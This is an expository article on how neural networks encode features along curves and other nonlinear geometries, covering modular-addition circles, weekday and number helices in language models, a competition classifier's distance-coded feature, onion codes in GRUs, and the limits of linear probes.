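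The networks with ordinary attention behaved more like Clocks. Attention can multiply, because the amount of attention can depend on one input while the copied vector depends on the other. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied also fits the Clock description better. Its output weights read ten directions from the ReLU units, two for each circle. Nanda and colleagues found that cos(A + B) or sin(A + B) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in the activity along each direction. If the signal had the full Pizza factor, the match would account for only 81%.

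Later work has blurred the distinction between Clock and Pizza networks. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that the hidden units of both trace the same flat disc, with over 99% of the variance in two principal components. The outputs of Clock networks also depend on A − B, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of Pizza networks. The geometry differed only in networks that receive the two inputs side by side instead of added together. Their activations form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, on which each input has its own angle.

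Interventions show that these networks use their circles. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the activity of the ReLU units, the prediction error halved. When they removed only those directions, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability. The output weights read this curved code linearly. But Zhong and colleagues also showed that networks with the same circular embeddings can compute the sum differently, so the shape doesn't identify the algorithm.

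*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found circles in networks trained on modular addition. It notes that these findings conflict with neural collapse, a theory of how classifiers arrange their classes, which predicts that P possible answers will spread over P − 1 dimensions rather than lie on a circle in two. The number of circles, one per frequency, varies by architecture. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found three to eight frequencies in one-layer transformers and all of the roughly p/2 available frequencies in networks without attention.

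*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a two-layer ReLU network that adds any given number of inputs, with weights like those of the Pizza algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to draw the answer.

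### Weekdays and months in language models

A circle is expected in a network trained only to add modulo 113, but language models learn from ordinary text. Engels and colleagues searched language models for multidimensional features without deciding in advance what these features should represent.

Engels and colleagues started from the directions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had learned. Training penalises every extra active direction, so an SAE incurs a lower penalty by representing a circle with many directions spread around it, using one or two at a time, than with two perpendicular axes that are both active for most points. Neighbouring directions are similar, so they linked every pair whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. They also used spectral clustering. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted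 the results along the principal components.

In GPT-2, three clusters contained the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. The weekdays and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger model. To check whether an automated search could have found the GPT-2 clusters, Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 clusters using two scores for irreducibility, which test whether a feature splits into simpler parts. The three clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, though one of the three dropped to 105th when the scores were combined differently. On one of the scores, the separability index, the weekdays reach 0.95 bits, while most clusters fall below 0.2, according to a researcher's online reading notes, *Notes on Geometry Papers*. The scores narrow the search considerably, but many high-scoring clusters had no obvious meaning. Engels and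 colleagues don't know whether features like the three circles are rare or whether their method misses them.

Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is" were used to test whether models use the circles. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would get, so its circles don't help it with this task. Oddly, the two larger models failed when the same problems were written as plain arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

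The intervention on the larger models replaced one day or month with another:

- Take the activations at the word for the day or month and reduce them to their top five principal components.
- Train a linear probe to map each one to its ideal point on a circle, so that the seven days sit 360/7 degrees apart.
- Move the activation to the ideal point for a different day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts.

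The researchers subtracted the model's score for the answer that fits the new day from its score for the original answer, so a negative gap means the new answer scored higher. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average gap for weekdays was −2.58. Across both models and tasks, moving the point on the circle in early layers worked almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation. It stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt.

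The circle intervention usually also worked better than replacing all five principal components, but this comparison isn't quite fair. Replacing the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, so it still held traces of the original day, while the circle intervention averaged those traces away.

Engels and colleagues also replaced activations at layer 5 of Mistral 7B with points that the model would never produce, at many angles and at distances from zero to twice the normal radius. The model's answers depended mainly on the angle. This is better evidence for a circle than swapping one day for another, which would also work if the model represented the seven days as unrelated points.

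The plane they had found with the SAE also worked, giving a gap of −2.01 at layer 8, a slightly weaker effect than the probe's. But when they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane gave −2.32 and the probe had almost no effect. Although the SAE was not trained on the weekday task, its plane apparently captured a more stable feature.

The seven days of the week give only seven points, which could be the corners of a heptagon with no points between them. To look for intermediate points, the researchers used phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral 7B, the early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late one closer to Tuesday, so the circle also includes times within a day. The researchers only plotted these points and didn't test whether the model uses them.

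In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), the first version of their paper, Engels, Liao and colleagues claimed to have found the first circular representation to emerge in a large language model. In the published version, they acknowledge that Yedidia had already found a helix in GPT-2's position vectors, the learned vectors that mark where a token stands in the text. They claim to be first only in finding circles of concepts that affect a model's output.

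The circles are also less flat than they looked in the original two-dimensional plots. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley plotted Mistral 7B's representations of the weekdays and months in three dimensions in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. Both loops rise and fall along the third component.

The interventions show that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles. The shape alone would not show this, because correlations in text can produce a circle of months. Training may have first produced the circles from those correlations, and the models may have learned to use them later.

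### Numbers as a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models represent numbers with a line combined with several circles, although a straight line would seem to be the natural code for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively.

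In GPT-J's activations after its first layer, the largest principal component grew roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. The activations also repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a linear function of

a, cos(360°a/T) and sin(360°a/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The numbers 37 and 47 occupy the same place on the three circles with short periods and differ only on the line and on the circle with period 100. The period of 100 was chosen partly because it was prominent in the data and partly because people write numbers in base ten.

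A line plus one circle makes an ordinary helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call a line plus four circles a generalised helix. Its formula has nine terms, but the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so the helix spans at most eight dimensions.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they gave the model a different first number, a′, and then replaced the activation at that number with the helix's value for a. They recorded how much this raised the model's score for the answer that fits a. The table compares the helix with the real activation for a and with three other approximations, at the layer where each worked best:

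| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

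For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the real activation, more than the nine principal components did. The circles alone achieved 82%, so the straight part contributes little. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which makes it unlikely that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

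The principal components do better than the helix on three of the other tasks. As Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge, the activations must therefore contain information about numbers that the formula leaves out.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also traces how GPT-J combines the helices for two numbers, a and b, into a helix for their sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then produce the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the feed-forward units are enough for 80% of the sums that the model can solve. The inputs to these units are periodic in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods as the helix.

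Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that GPT-J uses trigonometric identities, as the small networks do. The second harmonic of a ReLU unit is one way to do this, and they note that Yip and colleagues found one-layer Pizza networks using many units as a numerical integral for the same purpose. Nobody has shown that GPT-J works this way. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for a + b has less effect on the answer, and they think the model's gated units may be the reason.

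Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a different account of the same models by Nikankin and colleagues, who argue that models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in specific units rather than a definite algorithm. The two accounts could both be partly right, since a unit that responds when a sum ends in 3 is a heuristic and also detects a position on the circle with period 10.

More recently, the interpretability company Goodfire (2026) announced that Feucht and colleagues had found a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. If the result holds up, it would strengthen the case in this model, where the earlier evidence was weakest.

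### Colours, dates and years

Modell and colleagues asked what distances along such curves mean. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For dates, the distance is the number of days between them, going whichever way round the year is shorter. Their theory has two hypotheses:

- Each value corresponds to one vector of length 1, and the correspondence is continuous in both directions.
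- For values that are close together, the cosine similarity of their vectors depends only on the distance between the values and falls as that distance grows.

Under the first hypothesis, quantities with two ends, such as years, must form an open curve, and cyclic ones, such as dates of the year, must form a loop. Either shape can bend by any amount.

The second determines the lengths. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance between their endpoints is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity). If the vectors for two feature values a small distance d apart have a cosine similarity of about 1 − κd², where κ is a constant, their endpoints are about √(2κ) × d apart. A path along the curve consists of many such small steps, so its length is √(2κ) times the distance covered in the feature's values.

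For a plain circle, with d in radians, κ is 1/2 and the factor is 1. For the five-dimensional rippled curve in the ringing example, κ is 0.87 and the factor is 1.32. Steps along that curve have the same length everywhere, despite the ringing. Distance along the curve is therefore a more reliable measure of how far apart two values are than the cosine similarity of distant points.

Modell and colleagues tested this on three examples. They collected embeddings for colour names and for the days of the year from an OpenAI model that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers. For the third example, the years 1900 to 1999, they used the GPT-2 cluster that Engels and colleagues had found. To estimate distances along each curve, they linked every point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links.

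Colours and dates both formed bent loops, with the colours in the order of the standard colour wheel. Distance along the date loop had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. The match between distance along the colour loop and distance around the colour wheel was weaker.

The years formed a winding open curve, although the two-dimensional plots had made them look like a circle. Their order along the curve was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but their spacing was not even. Recent years were further apart. A logarithmic scale fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99 between distance along the curve and distance in

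log(2019 − year)

where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. Such a scale is plausible for a model that learned from web text, which probably discusses recent years in more detail. But Modell and colleagues tried it only after evenly spaced years had failed, so it needs a test on another model.

All three examples concern shape alone. Modell and colleagues edited no activations, and the colours and dates come from the final output of an embedding model, so no later layer uses them. The good fits also depend on some of the researchers' choices. For the colours and dates, they had to discard all but the first few principal components, even though the others often showed clear structure. A single link between two distant stretches of a curve can badly distort estimates of distance along it, and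 the researchers report that such links often have to be removed by hand.

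## Can a ReLU layer hold a feature that no single direction reveals?

A ReLU layer can hold a feature that no linear readout recovers. Circles of weekdays and helices of numbers are different, because weighted sums of the activations still recover their coordinates even though the shapes are curved. In 2026 BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, set a competition called *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* about a small text classifier. BlueDot told entrants that the classifier doesn't represent one of its eight features linearly at a certain layer, and asked them to find the feature and describe its geometry. BlueDot built the classifier to have such a feature, so the example shows that nonlinear encodings are possible and how one works, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

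### A feature that a linear probe misses

The classifier begins with MiniLM, a pre-trained encoder that turns a sentence into 384 numbers. A five-layer ReLU network then predicts eight yes-or-no features: whether the text mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, whether it is a question, and whether its sentiment is positive. A text can have several of these features at once. The competition concerned the output of the second hidden layer, which has 64 ReLU units.

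One entrant trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe for each feature and compared their AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For seven features, both probes scored at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.487 and the nonlinear probe scored 0.987.

The entrant then checked whether "country" was a combination of two other features. For example, if texts mentioned a country exactly when they mentioned a food or a person but not both, the layer would not need to encode "country" separately. The entrant combined each of the 21 pairs of other features in three ways ("and", "or" and "exactly one"). The best of these 63 combinations matched the country labels for only 51.2% of texts.

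### Distance from a centre

Principal component analysis didn't show the shape clearly, because the other seven features also spread the activations out. Another entrant therefore trained a probe with a bottleneck, which reduces the 64 activations to k weighted sums and then predicts "country" from those sums with a small nonlinear network. With k = 2 it was right for 97.3% of sentences, about the same as a nonlinear probe on all 64 units (96.7%), so a single plane contains nearly all the information needed to predict "country".

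In this plane, sentences that mention a country form four small clusters near the centre, and the other sentences lie further out. A sentence's direction from the centre predicts food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but it predicts whether the sentence mentions a country no better than guessing, because that feature is encoded in the distance from the centre.

A simplified version puts sentences about food on the right and sentences with positive sentiment at the top. The four groups of sentences that don't mention a country are at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Mentioning a country moves a sentence to a third of its original distance from the centre, for example from (3, 1) to (1, 0.33). Sentences that mention a country are therefore 1.05 from the centre and the others are 3.16 from it, so a distance threshold of 2 separates them.

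No linear readout can do this. Each group has a counterpart on the opposite side of the centre with the same answer for "country". If the groups are equally common, any weighted sum is distributed symmetrically around the same midpoint for both answers, so its AUC is exactly 0.5.

A single flat cut could still beat guessing. The rule "no country if the horizontal coordinate is above 2, otherwise country" is right for 75% of sentences in the simplified version, because it correctly labels half of those without a country. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, doesn't find this cut. Its error is the same for any set of weights and its mirror image, and is lowest when the weights are zero.

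### Testing whether the network uses the distance

The entrant edited the activations to test whether later layers use the distance. Moving the activations of sentences without a country towards the centre, while keeping their direction and the other 62 dimensions fixed, changed the network's prediction for "country" in 82.1% of cases. Moving the activations of sentences with a country outwards changed it in 99.2%. The predictions for the other seven features changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases.

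The inward edits failed for nearly a fifth of sentences, perhaps because the probe's plane differs slightly from the one the network uses. The entrant looked for the network's plane by computing the gradient of the "country" output for each sentence, which is the direction in activation space that changes the output fastest. Across sentences, 97.3% of the gradients' variation lay in two dimensions. This is expected if the output depends on distance from a centre, because the outward direction differs from sentence to sentence. If the later layers read "country" along a single direction, the gradients would all lie along one line.

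The gradient plane and the probe's plane overlapped by 0.757, where identical planes score 1 and random planes in 64 dimensions score about 0.18. The random baseline is probably too low, because the next experiment showed that 53 of the 64 units are inactive for nearly every sentence, and two random planes in the remaining 11 dimensions would overlap by about 0.43. The probe's plane is therefore clearly related to the one the network uses, but far from identical to it.

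In another test, the entrant moved every sentence to the average position in the probe's plane. Accuracy on "country" fell to 50.1%, while accuracy on the other features fell by at most about two percentage points. The later layers therefore have no second copy of "country", but they must have second copies of food and sentiment, since the edit also erased the direction that carries both.

### How one ReLU step hides the feature and the next layer restores it

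A linear probe can recover "country" from this layer before the ReLU. Nearly all of that signal is in 53 units whose pre-activations are negative for almost every sentence. A linear probe on these units was right for 98.1% of sentences, compared with 47.6% for a probe on the other 11 units.

ReLU sets all these negative values to 0, which deletes the linear copy and leaves only the distance code in the other units.

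The distance code was already present before the ReLU step, where distance from the centre predicted "country" with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 94.8% after it. The pre-activations are weighted sums of the first hidden layer's activations, so that layer must contain both copies. A third entrant trained linear probes whose results fit this account, with accuracies of 99% at the first hidden layer, 43% at the second and 96% at the third.

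The third layer makes "country" linearly readable again by measuring distance from the centre, as in the cluster-inside-a-ring example. Its 16 most important units for "country" respond in different outward directions. These directions aren't evenly spaced, so the network's boundary for "country" is an ellipse rather than a circle.

In a classifier like this, each output is a threshold on a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so every feature it predicts well must be linearly readable there. Someone who ran linear probes on every layer would notice that "country" stops being readable at the second hidden layer and becomes readable again at the third.

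BlueDot's announcement doesn't explain how the organisers trained the network. One entrant suspected that they had penalised linear readability at this layer, which would also explain the silent units. Lack of space probably isn't the reason for the code, because a layer with 53 silent units has plenty of room for one more direction.

### Distance in a plane or magnitude along one axis?

The entrant who compared AUCs described the geometry differently, as a single axis that encodes both food and country. In this account, the side of the midpoint a text falls on indicates whether it mentions food, and its distance from the midpoint indicates whether it mentions a country.

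This description came from a quadratic probe, which can use its inputs, their squares and their products. On the first eight principal components, it reached an AUC of 0.973. The quadratic part of such a probe is always equivalent to a weighted sum of squared positions along perpendicular axes. The two largest weights in magnitude were −8.47 and −2.58, and the other six had magnitudes below 1. The axis with the weight of −8.47 had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the linear probe's direction for food. The squared position along the food direction, used alone, predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

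Both descriptions fit because of where the sentences lie. In the simplified version, the horizontal coordinate is 3 or −3 without a country and 1 or −1 with one, so "more than 2 from the midpoint horizontally" and "more than 2 from the centre" classify every group the same way. They would differ for a point straight above the centre, such as (0, 3), but no group lies there. The bottleneck probe also reached 94.7% with k = 1, because a bullseye projected onto one dimension is still a middle segment with the other points on both sides.

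Editing can distinguish the two accounts because it can put activations where no sentence produces them. When the first set of edits placed activations all over the plane, the network output "country" only inside the ellipse. If the code used only one axis, the network would output "country" throughout an endless band. The network's response therefore depends on both dimensions, though not equally. The quadratic probe's weights of −8.47 and −2.58 are consistent with this if its inputs kept their original scale, since they give an ellipse about 1.8 times as long as it is wide.

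The same entrant had first tried two simpler rules. Assigning each sentence to the class with the nearer average was right for 49.5% of sentences. The entrant concluded that sentences with a country have no common centre, but this rule draws a flat boundary between the two averages, so it must fail whenever the classes share a centre. Using the length of the activation vector did better, with an AUC of 0.79. But length measures distance from the origin, and the centre of a pattern in a ReLU layer generally lies elsewhere because activations can't be negative.

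### A magnitude code that arose in training

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a linearly unreadable code that nobody had designed. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single list of numbers, its state, as memory. For each number in the state, a gate z between 0 and 1 sets how much of the old value h to replace with a new candidate u:

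new h = (1 − z) × h + z × u

GRUs use S-shaped functions for the gates and candidates, so this is evidence about what training can produce and not about ReLU in particular.

The network reads between one and nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30, followed by a start signal. It must then repeat the tokens in order, receiving its own previous output as input at each step. Csordás and colleagues trained five networks of each size, with 48 to 1,024 numbers in the state, on a million sequences.

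Csordás et al. (2024) expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace of a recurrent network's state. In the smallest networks, they found that every position uses the same directions at a different scale. They call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the first token before it can read the second.

They built a toy model with this code, in which each token is stored at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. The sequence c, a, c becomes

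1 × c + 0.4 × a + 0.16 × c = 1.16c + 0.4a

where a and c stand for the vectors of those tokens. The strongest token is c, so the model outputs c and subtracts 1 × c. That leaves 0.4a + 0.16c, so the next output is a, and the last is c. Because 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on never adds up to more than 0.67, later tokens can't drown out an earlier one. All five trained copies of the toy model repeated every test sequence correctly.

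A weighted sum can recover the first token but not the second. If the vectors for different tokens are perpendicular, the strength of c in the state of a three-token sequence depends on which positions contain c:

| Strength of c | Is c first? | Is c second? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.16 | no | no |
| 0.4 or 0.56 | no | yes |
| 1 or 1.16 | yes | no |
| 1.4 or 1.56 | yes | yes |

A threshold of 0.78 determines whether c is first. No single threshold determines whether c is second, because the answer alternates as the value increases. The code resembles a scheme that packs two numbers into the decimal digits of one number. Elhage and colleagues doubted that gradient descent would easily find that scheme.

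### How the size of the network changes the code

Csordás and colleagues tested the three possible codes by editing the network's state after it had read a sequence and checking whether it repeated the altered sequence. For one edit, they assumed that each position had a separate subspace. They learned a rotation of the state, assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position, and copied the dimensions for some positions from another sequence's state. For example, copying the first and third positions of "p q r s" into "k l m n" should make the network repeat "p l r n". For a second edit, they assumed that each pair of neighbouring tokens had a subspace.

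The onion edit used one learned vector E for each token and a learned scale s for each position j:

new state = old state + s_j × (E_new − E_old)

The table gives the percentage of successes for each edit, and for two probes that had to decode the whole sequence from the state at once:

| Size of state | Sequences repeated | Position edit | Pair edit | Onion edit | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
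|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 | 1 | 2 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 | 1 | 4 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 | 31 | 55 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 | 89 | 98 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 | 100 |

With 512 or more numbers in the state, the networks store each position in its own subspace. At 256 they seem to store pairs, and at 48 and 64 only the onion edit works. This difference also appears in the gates. In a network of size 1,024, different gates close abruptly at different positions, which freezes part of the state for each token. At size 64, all the gates close gradually together, so each new token enters at a smaller scale.

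The onion edit also succeeds in the large networks, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the edit's adjustable scales can imitate gates that shut one after another. The case for onion codes in the small networks also depends on the failure of the other edits and on a control. In the control, the researchers fixed the parameters that make the scale depend exponentially on position, and the onion edit succeeded only 21% of the time at size 64.

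Even the nonlinear probe failed on the small networks, although a probe of similar size easily recovers "country" in the BlueDot classifier. A probe that reads and removes one token at a time decoded 97% of sequences at size 64. The probes had to decode whole sequences, so a score near zero doesn't mean that every token is unreadable, and at least in the toy model the first token can be read.

A shortage of space, the explanation Csordás and colleagues give, only partly explains the onion code. Giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction in each of nine positions would take 270 directions (they say 300), while the onion code needs only 30. But when they trained networks of size 64 that received no feedback while repeating, the networks repeated every sequence correctly, and a linear probe decoded 89% of sequences from their states. A linear code therefore fits in 64 dimensions. Feedback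 makes the onion code workable, because the network can subtract each token after producing it.

The code suits a list that the network reads back in order, but not a memory from which later steps need a single item. It also depends on numerical precision. At a ratio of 0.4, the ninth token has 0.07% of the first token's scale, which is less than the rounding error of the 16-bit numbers that many networks use. The GRUs still learned the task with such numbers, possibly by spreading each token over many parts of the state. Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models face similar pressure because they store an enormous number of features in comparatively few dimensions, but they didn't test any language models.

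### The search for such codes in larger models

Two years later, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) listed six papers with counterexamples to the view that models store all features as directions. Four of them report circles or spirals, whose coordinates are linearly readable. One reports what the survey calls a centroid affinity representation in an image model and GPT-2 Large. Only one reports the onion code, in the original GRUs.

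In later experiments on related codes, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* trained a linear probe for each position on recurrent networks that had read six numbers, as the 2026 paper describes. Accuracy was nearly perfect for simple recurrent networks but lower at some positions for GRUs and LSTMs. An onion code could produce this pattern, but so could other kinds of interference.

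*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested whether five transformer attention heads encode a token's position in the length of their output vector. Length correlated only weakly with position (at most 0.31 in absolute value), and the heads encoded position as a smooth curve in two dimensions. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) gives some evidence for magnitude codes, finding that the length of an activation reflects how deeply a word is nested in a sentence's grammar, but presents this as a working hypothesis for one type of normalisation. Length can also be read linearly if the activations share a common direction, so this isn't yet an example of a feature that no single direction reveals.

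Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello, appeared to hold features that no single direction reveals until researchers changed what they probed for. The first researchers to probe it for the colour of the disc on each square found that linear probes did poorly, while nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then probed for "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player about to move. Lee and colleagues report linear accuracy of 62% to 75% for colours and 99% for the new labels. Black and white take turns, so a direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next.

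The code in the BlueDot classifier has a similar structure. Mentioning a country moves the activation left in sentences about food and right in other sentences. Suppose the layer also stores food along a separate direction as 1 or −1, which is plausible because removing the plane did not erase the information about food. In the simplified version, the horizontal coordinate minus twice the food value is then 1 if the text mentions exactly one of food and country, and −1 otherwise. A linear probe for this unusual feature should therefore succeed where a probe for "country" fails. In Othello, "mine" is a natural feature for a player to use, but the classifier has to report "country" itself.

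Language models may make many such combinations linearly readable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that models often have a readout direction for "exactly one of these two features is present", as well as a direction for each feature. Where such a direction exists, we can read the combination without relabelling.

Broader comparisons of linear and nonlinear probes have found few large gaps. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's grammatical form, such as past tense, and for its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". A linear probe usually recovered the grammatical form with over 90% accuracy at every depth. The dictionary form became harder to recover in deeper layers, and nonlinear probes did slightly better on it. They also did better when each word was given a random label, so some of their advantage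 reflects memorisation. The comparison gives little support to Li and Subramani's claim that word identity becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared linear probes for social bias with small neural networks in 72 settings across six models. The neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 AUC in only four settings, and by at most 0.035. But each probe had only 300 training examples, and a nonlinear probe might need more to find a two-dimensional bullseye among hundreds of dimensions.

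*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found a few more candidates. It studied vectors that make a language model carry out a task when added to its activations, and tested whether the correct answer could be read from the model's intermediate layers. In 5 of 72 combinations of model and task (6.9%), a nonlinear probe could read the answer but the model's own output weights could not, with or without a rescaling of each coordinate. An ordinary linear probe is more flexible than either of these simpler decoders, so some of the five answers may still be linearly readable.

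*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that considerable evidence points to structure that linear probes miss. For example, a probe for grammatical relations between words in a sentence needs a quadratic readout, like the one that recovers "country". The paper also warns that a sufficiently powerful probe can succeed through its own computation even if the representation is not usefully organised.

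There are theoretical reasons to expect linearly unreadable codes to be uncommon. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that the architecture of language models makes their features linearly readable. The argument is easiest for the last layer, because a language model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues point out that two proofs of linear structure cover only that layer. The proofs therefore don't apply to intermediate layers, where the BlueDot network has its linearly unreadable code for "country".

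This evidence doesn't establish how common such codes are. Researchers mostly probe for properties they can name and label, and they are less likely to notice a code that no linear probe finds. In the Wikipedia autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues, thousands of words were in non-linear superposition, by a standard that counts a feature as linearly readable only if a weighted sum returns its value. Features that even a threshold on a weighted sum can't detect reliably have so far been clearly shown only in a network built for a competition and in small GRUs trained to repeat short lists.

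## Which tests tell a curved code from a straight one?

The layer BlueDot asked entrants to study contains information about countries, and Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters along a curve. A researcher who used only linear probes would miss the country information and mistake the curve for a straight line. Researchers can use probes to find out which information a layer contains, and plots and fitted curves to describe how the activations are arranged. They have to edit the activations to find out what later layers respond to.

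### What a linear probe can rule out

A linear probe's success is evidence that a feature can be read linearly, but it doesn't show whether the code is a line or a gentle curve. For example, a linear probe predicts Haiku's character count with an R² of 0.985, even though the count is encoded along a curve.

Researchers can learn more from the same probe if they train it on part of the range and test it on the rest. For example, an arc can place t at (cos t, sin t), with t from 0 to 90 degrees. A probe trained only on values up to 45 learns the formula 22.5 + 58.2 × sin(t − 22.5°), which is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant. Its error is at most a quarter of a degree up to 45, but its estimate at 90 is only 76. On a straight line with evenly spaced values, the probe would remain exact. However, uneven spacing can cause the same failure. If a layer stores the logarithm of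 a count along a straight line, a probe for the count is also inaccurate outside its training range.

A linear probe can fail because the information is absent, because it is present but not linearly readable, or because the probe had too few examples or the wrong labels. In Othello-GPT, for example, linear probes did poorly when discs were labeled "black" and "white" but well when they were labeled "mine" and "yours".

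Linear probes can also succeed when a feature isn't encoded linearly. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any assignment of "yes" and "no" to 4,097 points, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on examples it wasn't trained on.

### Probes that compute the feature themselves

A small neural network used as a probe can recover features that a linear probe misses, as it did for "country". But the probe can also compute a feature that the model never computed. Suppose a layer stores two on/off features along separate directions. A nonlinear probe can learn to detect whether exactly one of them is on, even if the model never uses that fact. If a layer preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe can recover any property of the input.

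Several controls help to separate what the model has done from what the probe has done:

- Random labels: researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same probe on it. The better the probe does, the more of its success on the real labels may be memorisation. The nonlinear probes of Li and Subramani had an advantage on random labels too.
- Other activations: researchers train the same probe on the model's input, or on a copy of the model with random weights. If it does just as well there, training hasn't made the feature any easier to find in this layer.
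- A narrow probe: researchers force the probe to work from a few weighted sums. The BlueDot entrant's probe needed only two, which left it less room to compute "country" from unrelated information.

If a nonlinear probe still does much better than a linear one after these controls, the layer probably contains a code that a linear probe can't read. A line or a gentle curve would produce little or no gap between the two probes. Neither result shows that the model uses the code.

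### What the averages show

To see the shape of a code, researchers usually average the activations for each value of the feature and apply PCA to the averages. If the averages lie on a line, the first component accounts for nearly all of the variance, whereas a curve spreads the variance over several components.

Plotting averages can completely miss a code that can't be read linearly. In the simplified version of the country code, the average activations for sentences with and without a country both lie exactly at the centre, so a plot of the two averages shows a single point. Researchers have to plot individual activations to see the pattern.

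Variance can also be a poor guide to what matters. In the helix (u, cos(180u°), sin(180u°)), with u spread evenly from −1 to 1, a quarter of the variance lies along the u axis. If the model shrinks the circle to a tenth of its size, the u axis accounts for 97% of the variance and the helix looks like a line. The next layer can still use the circle equally well if its weights on those two coordinates are ten times as large, as long as the noise is small compared with the shrunken circle.

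A matrix of similarities between the averages can also change when the network's predictions don't. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the hidden activations of a trained digit classifier by an invertible matrix and the output weights by its inverse. The two changes cancel, so the predictions stayed the same. But the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average, and about two of each input's ten nearest neighbours were replaced. In a small image classifier, cosine similarities changed by 0.05, and about as many neighbours were replaced.

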